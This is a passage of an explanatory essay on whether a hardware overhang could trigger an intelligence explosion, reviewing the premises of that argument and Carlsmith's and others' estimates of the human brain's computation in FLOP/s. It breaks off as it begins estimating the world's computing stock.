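# Would an intelligence explosion follow if all the world's computing hardware ran AI as efficiently as human brains?

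## What is the argument, and what would count as an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) does the work of improving AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. One argument for it starts with computer hardware. The world has an enormous number of computers, and a human brain may be equivalent to a fairly small one. If software could think as well as a person while using no more computation than a brain, existing computers could run a large population of artificial minds. Those minds could do AI research and write better software, which would allow the same computers to run more minds or smarter ones.

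Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which is roughly the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers a machine performs each second. FLOP without the "/s" is the total number of operations in a job, so FLOP/s is like speed and FLOP is like distance. The distinction matters because AI developers use computation in two ways. They train a model once, which takes a large number of FLOP. Then they run it, which researchers call inference, and this uses a certain number of FLOP/s for as long as the model is working.

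Suppose a training run takes 10^26 FLOP and lasts 10^7 seconds, about four months. The chips must then sustain 10^19 FLOP/s. If one copy of the finished model needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run, those chips can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, a popular introduction from the Future of Life Institute, similarly argues that because training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, whoever builds the first automated AI researcher can run a great many copies of it.

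### The six premises

Written out in full, the hardware argument has six steps.

1. A human brain performs a finite amount of computation, which researchers can estimate in FLOP/s.
2. The computing stock, meaning all the computing hardware in the world at a given date, can perform many times that amount.
3. Software could reach brain efficiency: human-level thinking from about as much computation per second as a human brain performs.
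4. The owners of the hardware could turn it over to that software.
5. The resulting minds would speed up AI research.
6. The faster research would keep accelerating, because each advance would add more to the research effort than the rising difficulty of the next advance takes away.

Only the comparison in premise 2 is arithmetic. Dividing the computing stock by the brain's FLOP/s gives the number of brain-equivalents, where one brain-equivalent is the amount of hardware that performs as much computation per second as one brain. Any error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s changes this number by the same factor, so an estimate a thousand times larger gives a thousand times fewer brain-equivalents.

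The brain estimate is an empirical question, but it has a conceptual difficulty because neurons do not multiply decimal numbers, so we cannot count a brain's floating-point operations. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, therefore estimated how much computing power would be enough to match what the brain can do, which depends on computers as well as neurons. Whether programmers can write software good enough to match the brain (premise 3) is also an empirical question. A brain estimate alone cannot settle it, because a computer can be fast enough for a task that nobody knows how to program.

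The handover of the hardware raises economic as well as engineering questions, because existing machines have owners and other jobs, and some would run a mind badly or not at all. The last two premises are also economic, since they treat research as a kind of production, with thinking and computing power going in and better AI coming out. Economists estimate how much output rises with inputs for farms and drug companies, and they can try to do the same for AI research. A large population of minds could speed research up without progress continuing to accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the initial speed-up and continued acceleration as separate claims. It first argues that companies could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, then uses an economic model to examine whether progress would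 go on accelerating.

Premises 2 to 4 together describe what forecasters call a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software, so there are probably many such systems soon after the first. In the opposite case, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI systems are rare and costly for a while.

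The six steps describe one of several routes to an intelligence explosion. Software that needed a hundred times as much computation as a brain to do the same work could still contribute to an explosion if factories kept making chips. An error in one of the steps would therefore weaken the argument from existing hardware, but it would not show that an explosion is impossible.

### From Moravec's hardware to Grace's question

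In the early 1970s, the AI pioneer John McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theory was missing. His student Hans Moravec had been trying to make a mainframe see in stereo and had found it far too slow even for that. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how this experience led him to try to estimate how much hardware a whole nervous system would require.

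*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the best-known estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. It scaled up from the retina, a piece of nervous tissue whose job robot-vision programs could already imitate. Moravec forecast that cheap machines would be fast enough in the 2020s. By the same estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred, but Moravec did not expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful and inexpensive. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The question of who would provide the hardware, and at what price, was therefore part of the argument early on.

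Moravec's calculation bears on when human-level machines might arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, was concerned with how fast such machines would improve afterwards, and offered a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimisation power (O) is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance (R) is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise once AI reached human level, first because people would invest more money and attention, and later because the system would pass a "crossover" after which most of its improvement would come from its own work. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall or hold steady, and concluded that going from human level to radical superintelligence would likely take between minutes and a few years.

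Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, ran an online reading group on the book. Her notes on this chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, lay out the case in ten steps and add that she does not think it holds. The formula is true by definition, so the case depends on how effort and difficulty change. She considered the most controversial step to be the one from a high ratio of effort to difficulty to explosive growth or an imminent crossover. She also gave an example of a weak feedback loop. Suppose Google improves its search engine so that people find things 10% faster, and Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This is a kind of AI-assisted self-improvement, but it would take a very long time to make much difference. A commenter on the notes added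 that a hardware overhang is a one-off event, since idle machines can be put to work only once.

Grace (2016) returned to hardware in *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?* She started from the familiar story in which a new superintelligence steals most of the world's computers to run itself, and tried to work out how terrifying that step should be. The answer depends on how much hardware exists and how much intelligence a given amount of hardware yields. She had rough estimates of the first but no basis for estimating the second, because in 2016 nobody had produced general intelligence with any amount of computer hardware.

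She chose the brain as a stand-in partly because it is a physical machine that already produces intelligent behaviour. Its efficiency must therefore be possible, and one data point is better than none. She also had brain emulation in mind, which means copying a particular brain's structure into software in enough detail that the copy thinks as the original did. An emulation might well need about as much hardware as the brain it copies, "give or take some". At the time, the calculation yielded only a few hundred to about 1,500 extra minds, using the middle estimate of the brain's computing power (AI Impacts, 2016). The world's stock of computing hardware has grown a great deal since.

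The brain is an imperfect reference point because software might remain far less efficient for decades or become far more efficient, and the answer can differ by task. Moravec rated the human brain at 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second, an older unit of speed), yet put a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of one MIPS. A pocket calculator is far more efficient than the brain at long division, but the comparison is much harder to make for scientific research, which is the task that matters for an intelligence explosion.

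Later versions of the argument are therefore more about researchers than about minds in general. For instance, Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that millions of copies of an automated AI researcher will run on the tens of millions of AI chips forecast to exist by 2027, and that they will soon run at ten or more times human speed.

### Efficient in what sense?

People mean different things by "efficiency" when they compare AI with brains. In the hardware argument, it means the amount of thinking done per unit of computation. A program has brain efficiency if it does a person's thinking using about as many FLOP/s as the brain performs, regardless of how much electricity it uses or how long it took to train. Efficiency in this sense determines how many minds a given stock of hardware can run.

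Energy efficiency is separate from computational efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A program that needs 10^15 FLOP/s, running on a chip that performs 10^12 operations per joule, draws 1,000 watts. If 10^15 FLOP/s were also the right estimate for the brain, the program would match the brain in computation but use fifty times as much power. This gap would not change the number of minds the world's chips could run, because those chips already have a power supply. It would affect how much the minds cost to run and how quickly anyone could add more.

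People learn a language or a trade from much less material than is used to train an AI model, and some researchers consider this difference the central issue. The AI researcher François Chollet equates intelligence with the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, a definition that *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) mentions as one way of making intelligence measurable. A model can learn inefficiently in this sense and still need little computation to run. As Moravec pointed out in 1998, animals learn one at a time, but a program's learning can be copied, so each customer's copy is "born" fully educated. Even inefficient training adds little computation per copy when it is spread over a million copies. It adds more if the work keeps demanding new skills, or if every improved generation of AI has to be trained from the beginning, and both seem likely in research.

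Software progress is also measured separately for the computation needed to run a program, the computation needed to train it, and the data it needs to learn. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to run a leading image-recognition program fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving every 15 months. The computation needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For programs that play Atari video games, a different analysis found that the amount of data needed to reach a given skill halved every 10 to 18 months. These rates are similar, but they need not be, and only the computation needed to run an AI affects how many minds the hardware could support.

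### Three outcomes under one name

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky (2013) reprints the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and thought that machines would make all its successors.

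The reasoning does not justify "unquestionably", because each machine could design a better one without the total improvement ever becoming large. If the first redesign brings a 10% improvement, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines level off about 21% above where they began. An explosion requires the gains to hold up from one generation to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes on this, called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good also began from a machine cleverer than anybody alive, whereas the hardware argument begins from a large number of minds that are individually no better than people. Those minds could become cleverer, but not simply because there are many of them.

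Once such a population starts doing research, progress can follow three patterns. Suppose AI capability, on some measure, has been doubling every 12 months, and the new minds make research five times as fast, so that the next doubling takes 2.4 months. The table shows ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, under three rules for how long each later doubling takes. The figures are invented to illustrate the patterns.

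| Outcome | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 20% longer | 5.0 months | 12.4 months | 5.2 years |
| Steady fast growth | the same | 2.4 months | 2.4 months | 2 years |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 20% shorter | 1.0 month | 10 days | 10.7 months |

In the first row, research speeds up sharply and then slows, returning to its old pace by the tenth doubling, while in the last row it keeps getting faster. The three cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling ends after 5.3 months in the first row, 4.8 in the middle row and 4.3 in the last. A dramatic speed-up in the first half-year would therefore be poor evidence of an explosion.

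Bostrom's formula shows where the difference comes from. If AI supplies all the effort, O rises in proportion to I. Growth is then exponential, with a constant doubling time, as long as difficulty stays constant. If difficulty rises with I, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it falls, each takes less time. But intelligence has no natural unit, so "in proportion" has no clear meaning. Economists who model AI research usually track algorithmic efficiency instead, meaning how much AI capability a given amount of computation yields. This measure fits the hardware argument well, because if software can run the same mind on half the computation, the same hardware can run twice as many minds.

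An intelligence explosion in the strict sense is the last row of the table, continued over many doublings. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use the term more loosely. They say that any exact threshold of speed would be fairly arbitrary, and they would count a period of very fast progress as an explosion even if it never accelerated after the initial speed-up. They reserve "accelerating" for when each step in capability, such as that from the language model GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before. This is a demanding test because such steps have historically required exponentially growing inputs, so the inputs must grow faster than exponentially for the steps to keep getting shorter.

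Yudkowsky does not count a general economic speed-up as an intelligence explosion. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers running emulated brains replace skilled workers and the world economy's doubling time falls to months. No mind in the model is smarter than a human. If premises 1 to 5 of the hardware argument hold but premise 6 fails, the outcome would be close to the one in Hanson's model.

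The strict sense also requires more evidence than a short stretch of acceleration, as Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the whole hypothesis, points out. Most authors model an explosion as hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a definite date. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. (Growth in the last row of the table would also become infinite, with infinitely many doublings in exactly a year.) Nothing physical can grow to infinity, so any real explosion must end, and its importance depends on how far it gets first. World population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and in a famous model from 1960 it became infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in the United Nations projections that Thorstad cites, population levels off at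 around 11 billion by 2100.

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips through robots and automated factories. New factories take years, and new chip designs take many months to reach production in quantity. The main delay in the software loop was about three months in early 2025, the time it took to train a leading model. An argument based on existing hardware can rely only on the software loop. If the argument works, the result would be a software intelligence explosion, driven by better programs while the computing stock stays roughly fixed. It wouldn't have to wait for new factories, but the fixed hardware would limit how many experiments human or AI researchers could run at once.

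## How much computation does a human brain perform?

Premise 1 of the hardware argument requires an estimate of the brain's computation in FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. These probabilities are his own judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

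Much of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions. Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, and does not try to find the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. No number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge, but you could work out how many would be enough to do the same job, though a good engineer might manage with far fewer.

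He counts a computer as matching the brain if it can turn the same kinds of inputs into outputs that are just as good. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing a competent review of it within a week. The computer may use any method, and whether it would be conscious does not matter for his purposes.

Brain emulation is a stricter goal, because the software has to copy how a brain works as well as what it can do. In a 2008 roadmap for emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of running a human brain at several levels of detail:

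| What the software simulates | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their firing | 10^18 |
| The electrical behaviour of the cells in detail | 10^22 |
| The chemistry inside the cells | 10^25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

An informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation put the level of detail needed between individual neurons and cell chemistry, and the computation required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million. The participants may not have been typical of neuroscientists. The figures are also very rough. Carlsmith points out that the 10^18 figure doesn't seem to follow from the method behind the others, because 10^15 synapses updating 1,000 times a second at 10 FLOP per update would require 10^19 FLOP per second.

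Simulating something in detail can take far more computation than doing what it does. Carlsmith shows this with a computer chip, Nvidia's V100, which has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. An engineer who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Someone who counts a brain's parts without knowing how it works could overestimate its computation in the same way. They could also underestimate it by choosing a model too simple to do what the brain does.

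### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. A neuron receives signals from other neurons, and when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down its output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other cells. There the spike usually triggers the release of chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The size of the push is the synapse's weight. A process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that reproduces those signals accurately can leave out much of the biology.

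The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total. The average firing rate is less certain. Several older estimates used 100 spikes a second, which would take more energy than the brain has available. Lennie (2003) calculated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire about 0.16 times a second on average, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike a second.

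The remaining input is the number of FLOP needed for each spike that arrives at a synapse. In the simplest model it is one, because the computer only has to add the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, since most of the estimates he found put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits or less. His high estimate is 100 FLOP per spike. That covers the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar gives for computing how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for complications.

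| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

Of the three inputs, the FLOP per spike changes the result most, by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for each of the others. The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes, and this assumption affects the result more than any of the inputs. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, even one FLOP per update requires 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith regards the updates between spikes as an engineering inefficiency that better hardware could avoid.

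Different assumptions about firing rate explain some of the disagreement with older estimates. In 1998, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations a second. The same calculation with Carlsmith's firing rates gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15.

A model must also work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor expense. However, a neuron could fire at any moment, and a straightforward simulation has to check it at every time step. The cost depends on the model of the neuron:

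| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple rule in many artificial neural networks, every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron, every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the cell's electrical currents, every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| A large artificial neural network trained to imitate one neuron, every 1 ms | about 10^10 | about 10^21 |

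Carlsmith thinks modeling a neuron's firing takes less computation than the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic model in neuroscience, would require. Simpler models have predicted the firing of real neurons fairly well, at least in some conditions, and his impression is that a substantial fraction of computational neuroscientists with a view on the question, maybe a majority, would agree with him. He therefore uses the range 10^13 to 10^17 for firing too. But many of the successful predictions were for neurons in a dish, where experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing any processing the rest of the cell does on its inputs.

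Learning requires further computation, since a brain changes its synapses as it works. Some of these changes are too slow to need much. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appear or disappear over two weeks. Other changes happen within milliseconds. The usual way of training artificial neural networks takes about twice as much computation per step as running them, and several experts thought the brain's learning might need similarly little. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, but counts learning among his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also be adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane. The brain has many more ion channels than synapses, so learning could require much more computation.

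The overall range is still 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Adding the three parts would triple both ends, but Carlsmith considers the ranges too "made-up and arbitrary" for the tripling to be meaningful. His best guess for the middle of the range for this type of model is about 10^15 FLOP/s.

### Could neurons be doing much more?

The best evidence for a higher figure concerns dendrites, the branching fibres where a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and even produce their own spikes, whereas the simplest models treat them as only passing signals to the cell body. In one set of measurements in living animals, dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so those in dendrites probably serve some function.

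Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to find out how complicated a neuron's behaviour is by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex. A network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the model's output accurately, millisecond by millisecond. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Running the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

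This is a reason to take high figures seriously, but it is weaker than it looks. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could do the same job. They were also predicting the cell's exact voltage and the timing of individual spikes, and nobody knows whether a brain needs that much precision. A system can also be hard to predict without being good at computing. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test: teach a single living neuron a task that their network could learn, such as telling handwritten digits apart. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence against simple models of the neuron.

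Dario Amodei, who advised on Carlsmith's project, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much they can compute. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a threshold rule that takes 10 FLOP, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If it instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP rule before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so on these assumptions dendrites could not add more than about eleven times the original total.

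The argument has a gap because it compares two models that process every input at every step, while Carlsmith's own estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If a program also had to recalculate 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, the total could easily be a hundred times higher. Most models of dendrites have far fewer branches than this, and a program might not need to recalculate them so often. Even so, Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty about firing.

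Other cells and signals probably matter less. The brain contains glia, cells that scientists long thought only supported neurons. Some glia respond to signals and influence behaviour, at least in zebrafish. But the brain has about one glial cell per neuron, not ten as textbooks used to say, and by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including all of them would roughly double the total. Chemical signals that spread through the fluid between cells clearly affect how people think and feel, but they are slow and act on whole groups of cells at once. A neuron may need to spike several hundred times to release one packet of some of these chemicals. Updating a value every few seconds for a whole group of cells takes much less arithmetic than updating one every millisecond for each synapse.

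Molecular processes could raise the estimate the most. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating the brain molecule by molecule in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That figure would be relevant if molecules inside cells did calculations that no simpler model could capture. Carlsmith knows of no strong evidence that they do, but he says scientists could easily have missed it because they have poor tools for observing these processes in a living brain.

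A general reason for caution is that, in 2020, no simulation of even the worm *C. elegans* behaved like the real animal in a wide range of situations. The worm has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A shortage of computing power was not the main obstacle, so this doesn't directly support a high figure. But it means nobody had validated the simple models by simulating a whole animal with them.

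### Could a computer get by with much less?

Counting every synapse may overestimate the brain's useful computation, just as counting every transistor would overestimate a computer's. Neurons are unreliable, and at some synapses a spike has less than a 10% chance of releasing any neurotransmitter. The brain seems to compensate by using many neurons to represent the same thing, so that the errors average out. A digital computer is much more reliable and could store the same information once.

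Recordings from animals suggest there is a lot of this redundancy. Wärnberg and Kumar (2017) report that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of several thousand neurons. If a program could track those ten variables directly, it might need far less computation than Carlsmith estimates. He says he would look into this first if he had more time. The size of the reduction is hard to estimate because describing what a network is doing is easier than predicting what it will do next.

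Evolution also had to build the brain from slow parts, on a small energy budget, and without ever starting over. Some of the brain's activity may exist only to get around these limits, and a programmer with faster, more reliable hardware could leave it out.

Two other arguments for a low figure are less convincing. One is that people can manage without large parts of the brain. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one, and some of them have only mild intellectual problems. But the cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use. It also probably matters for some skilled tasks, such as surgery. Leaving it out probably wouldn't change the estimate by a factor of ten.

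The other argument that the brain does little computation is that very little information goes in and out. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that people's movements convey only about 10 to 40 bits per second. A neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send about 10. But low traffic alone doesn't limit computation, because a short question can take a lot of work to answer. Neurons are surely not factoring large numbers, but as an illustration, factoring RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took the equivalent of 900 years on a single processor core.

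Overall, Carlsmith finds the arguments for estimates below his range more persuasive than the arguments for estimates above it. He also warns that the people he interviewed may have favored low estimates because of how he found them.

### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec avoided the question of what neurons do by scaling up from the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. He treated each fibre as signalling edges or movement in one small patch of the scene, ten times a second. In his experience with robots, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. A million fibres, ten signals a second and 100 calculations per signal make 10^9 calculations a second for the whole retina.

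The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina, a ratio Moravec rounded up to 100,000. This gave him 10^14 calculations a second for the brain, the same as the 100 million MIPS in his 1998 article.

Both steps are open to question. The retina does more than detect edges and movement. For instance, it can anticipate where a moving object will be and signal when something expected fails to appear. The estimate could also be scaled by neurons or synapses instead of weight. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which could make the answer up to 100 times lower, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, which could make it up to 10 times higher. The retina also probably learns less than the rest of the brain, and its neurons have fewer connections.

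Carlsmith looked at two more recent models of the retina, both artificial neural networks that predict the spikes it sends to the brain. He estimated that running them for a whole human retina would take 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s.

He gives these results little weight, partly because the networks may be much larger than they need to be. One of them uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. An efficient image-recognition program can identify the contents of ten colour images a second, each about 20 times that size, with half as much computation. A program that does the retina's job might therefore need much less computation than one that predicts every spike.

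The brain's computation can also be estimated from image recognition programs, some of which sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. One such program needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to handle ten images a second. Suppose that fully matching human vision at this task would take 100 times more, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. The whole brain would then need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith also tries other assumptions, which give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

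The share of the brain that a visual task uses is little better than a guess, because the areas that handle vision do many things at once. Carlsmith wonders whether the question even makes sense, and likens it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Eric Drexler compared the brain with programs for speech recognition and translation, and concluded that its basic capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s, but he also had to guess how much of the brain each task uses. The estimates from vision offer some reassurance that the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not far too low, but they can't narrow it.

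### What the brain's energy use rules out

Landauer's principle lets us set an upper limit without knowing how the brain works. It states that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

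A computer that adds or multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the 8-bit answer erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could therefore perform no more than about 9 × 10^20 of these operations a second. Real digital circuits erase many more bits per multiplication, which would lower the limit to about 10^19 a second.

This limit applies to the brain only if the brain erases information roughly as computers do. In theory, a machine can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. The brain shows no sign of working this way. Such a machine would have to waste almost no energy, but a single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith were confident that the brain's abilities require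 fewer FLOP/s than the number of bits it could erase per second, and he thinks they are probably right.

The highest estimates exceed this limit. The 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s from the dendrite study is about twice what even an ideal 8-bit computer could do on 20 watts, and the 10^25 FLOP/s for simulating cell chemistry is about 10,000 times that computer's maximum. These figures can still be correct for the computation a simulation would need, but they are unlikely to describe how much useful computing the brain does, since the brain would have to be more efficient than any ordinary computer could be.

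### Memory and communication

A computer with enough FLOP/s could still fail to match a brain, because it also has to store and move information. Carlsmith's estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy. He notes that memory and connections are often the bottleneck in both AI and brain modelling.

The number of synapses gives a rough idea of how much memory a brain model needs. At one bit each, 10^14 synapses hold about 12 terabytes. At 4.7 bits each, the minimum that Bartol and colleagues (2015) inferred from their measurements, 10^15 synapses hold nearly 600 terabytes. A simulation must also record which neurons each synapse connects. Fiala (2007) allowed 128 bits per synapse, nearly all of them to identify the neurons it connects, which comes to 1,600 terabytes for 10^14 synapses.

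All this information has to reach the processors. If a computer read through Fiala's 1,600 terabytes every 10 milliseconds, it would have to move 160,000 terabytes a second. If it read only the synapses that receive a spike, and each received one spike a second, it would have to move 1,600 terabytes a second. The brain has less of a problem because it stores its memories where it uses them, whereas most computers keep memory and processors apart. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program recomputed the network's anatomy at every time step. This saved memory but required a great deal of extra arithmetic.

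Some researchers have tried to compare brains and computers by communication instead of arithmetic. They use traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. Treating synapses as the links, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain performs 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, somewhat more than supercomputers reached at the time.

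AI Impacts then converted the result into FLOP/s by assuming that brains have the same ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s as supercomputers. Eight supercomputers had each managed between one and two billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, so a brain with that ratio would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is little reason to think brains share this ratio, since engineers chose it to suit a supercomputer's work, and a brain could easily have far more communication for each unit of computation. *Human-level hardware timeline* (AI Impacts, 2017) acknowledges that the range does not account for uncertainty about whether the method is reliable. Carlsmith mentions the approach mainly to encourage others to develop it.

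### The trouble with a median

Grace's figure of a few hundred to 1,500 extra minds came from a different way of summarizing estimates of the brain's computation. AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity* gives a range of 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s for the brain and uses 10^18 FLOP/s, the median of the estimates known to AI Impacts. This median does not imply that the true value is equally likely to be higher or lower.

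Some published estimates are of the computation needed to match what the brain does, and others are of the computation needed to simulate its chemistry. AI Impacts did not check the estimates and found some hard to believe. Taking their median nevertheless treats them all as equally good answers to the same question. Many also share the same reasoning. Carlsmith lists nine that multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate and differ mostly in the numbers used, so if that method is wrong, all nine are wrong.

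The result also depends on which estimates we count. Moravec's estimate is 10^14, Drexler's is 10^15, and the three levels of emulation that the workshop participants thought most plausible require 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25. The median of these five is 10^18. But the last three come from a single document, and if we include only the lowest of them, the median falls to 10^15. Every calculation based on the median would then change by a factor of a thousand, with no new evidence about the brain.

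Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is a better starting point for the hardware argument, because he weighed the evidence and asked how much computation would be enough to do the brain's work. But his figure assumes that people can write software that does this work without copying the brain's biology. Grace was thinking partly of emulations, and if the only way to make a mind is to copy a brain in detail, running it may well take 10^18 FLOP/s or more.

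## How many brain-equivalent minds could the world's hardware run?

With the hardware of late 2026 and the median brain estimate, Grace's division gives about 100,000 minds, up from at most 1,500 in 2016. Using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s instead gives about 100 million. Both figures hold only if the software exists and every machine is available to run it.

### Grace's calculation

AI Impacts estimated the world's computing stock from spending on hardware, because nobody keeps a register of the world's computers. Some market research figures implied that the world spent over $1 trillion on hardware in 2015, while others implied less than half as much. AI Impacts used a range of $300 billion to $1.5 trillion.

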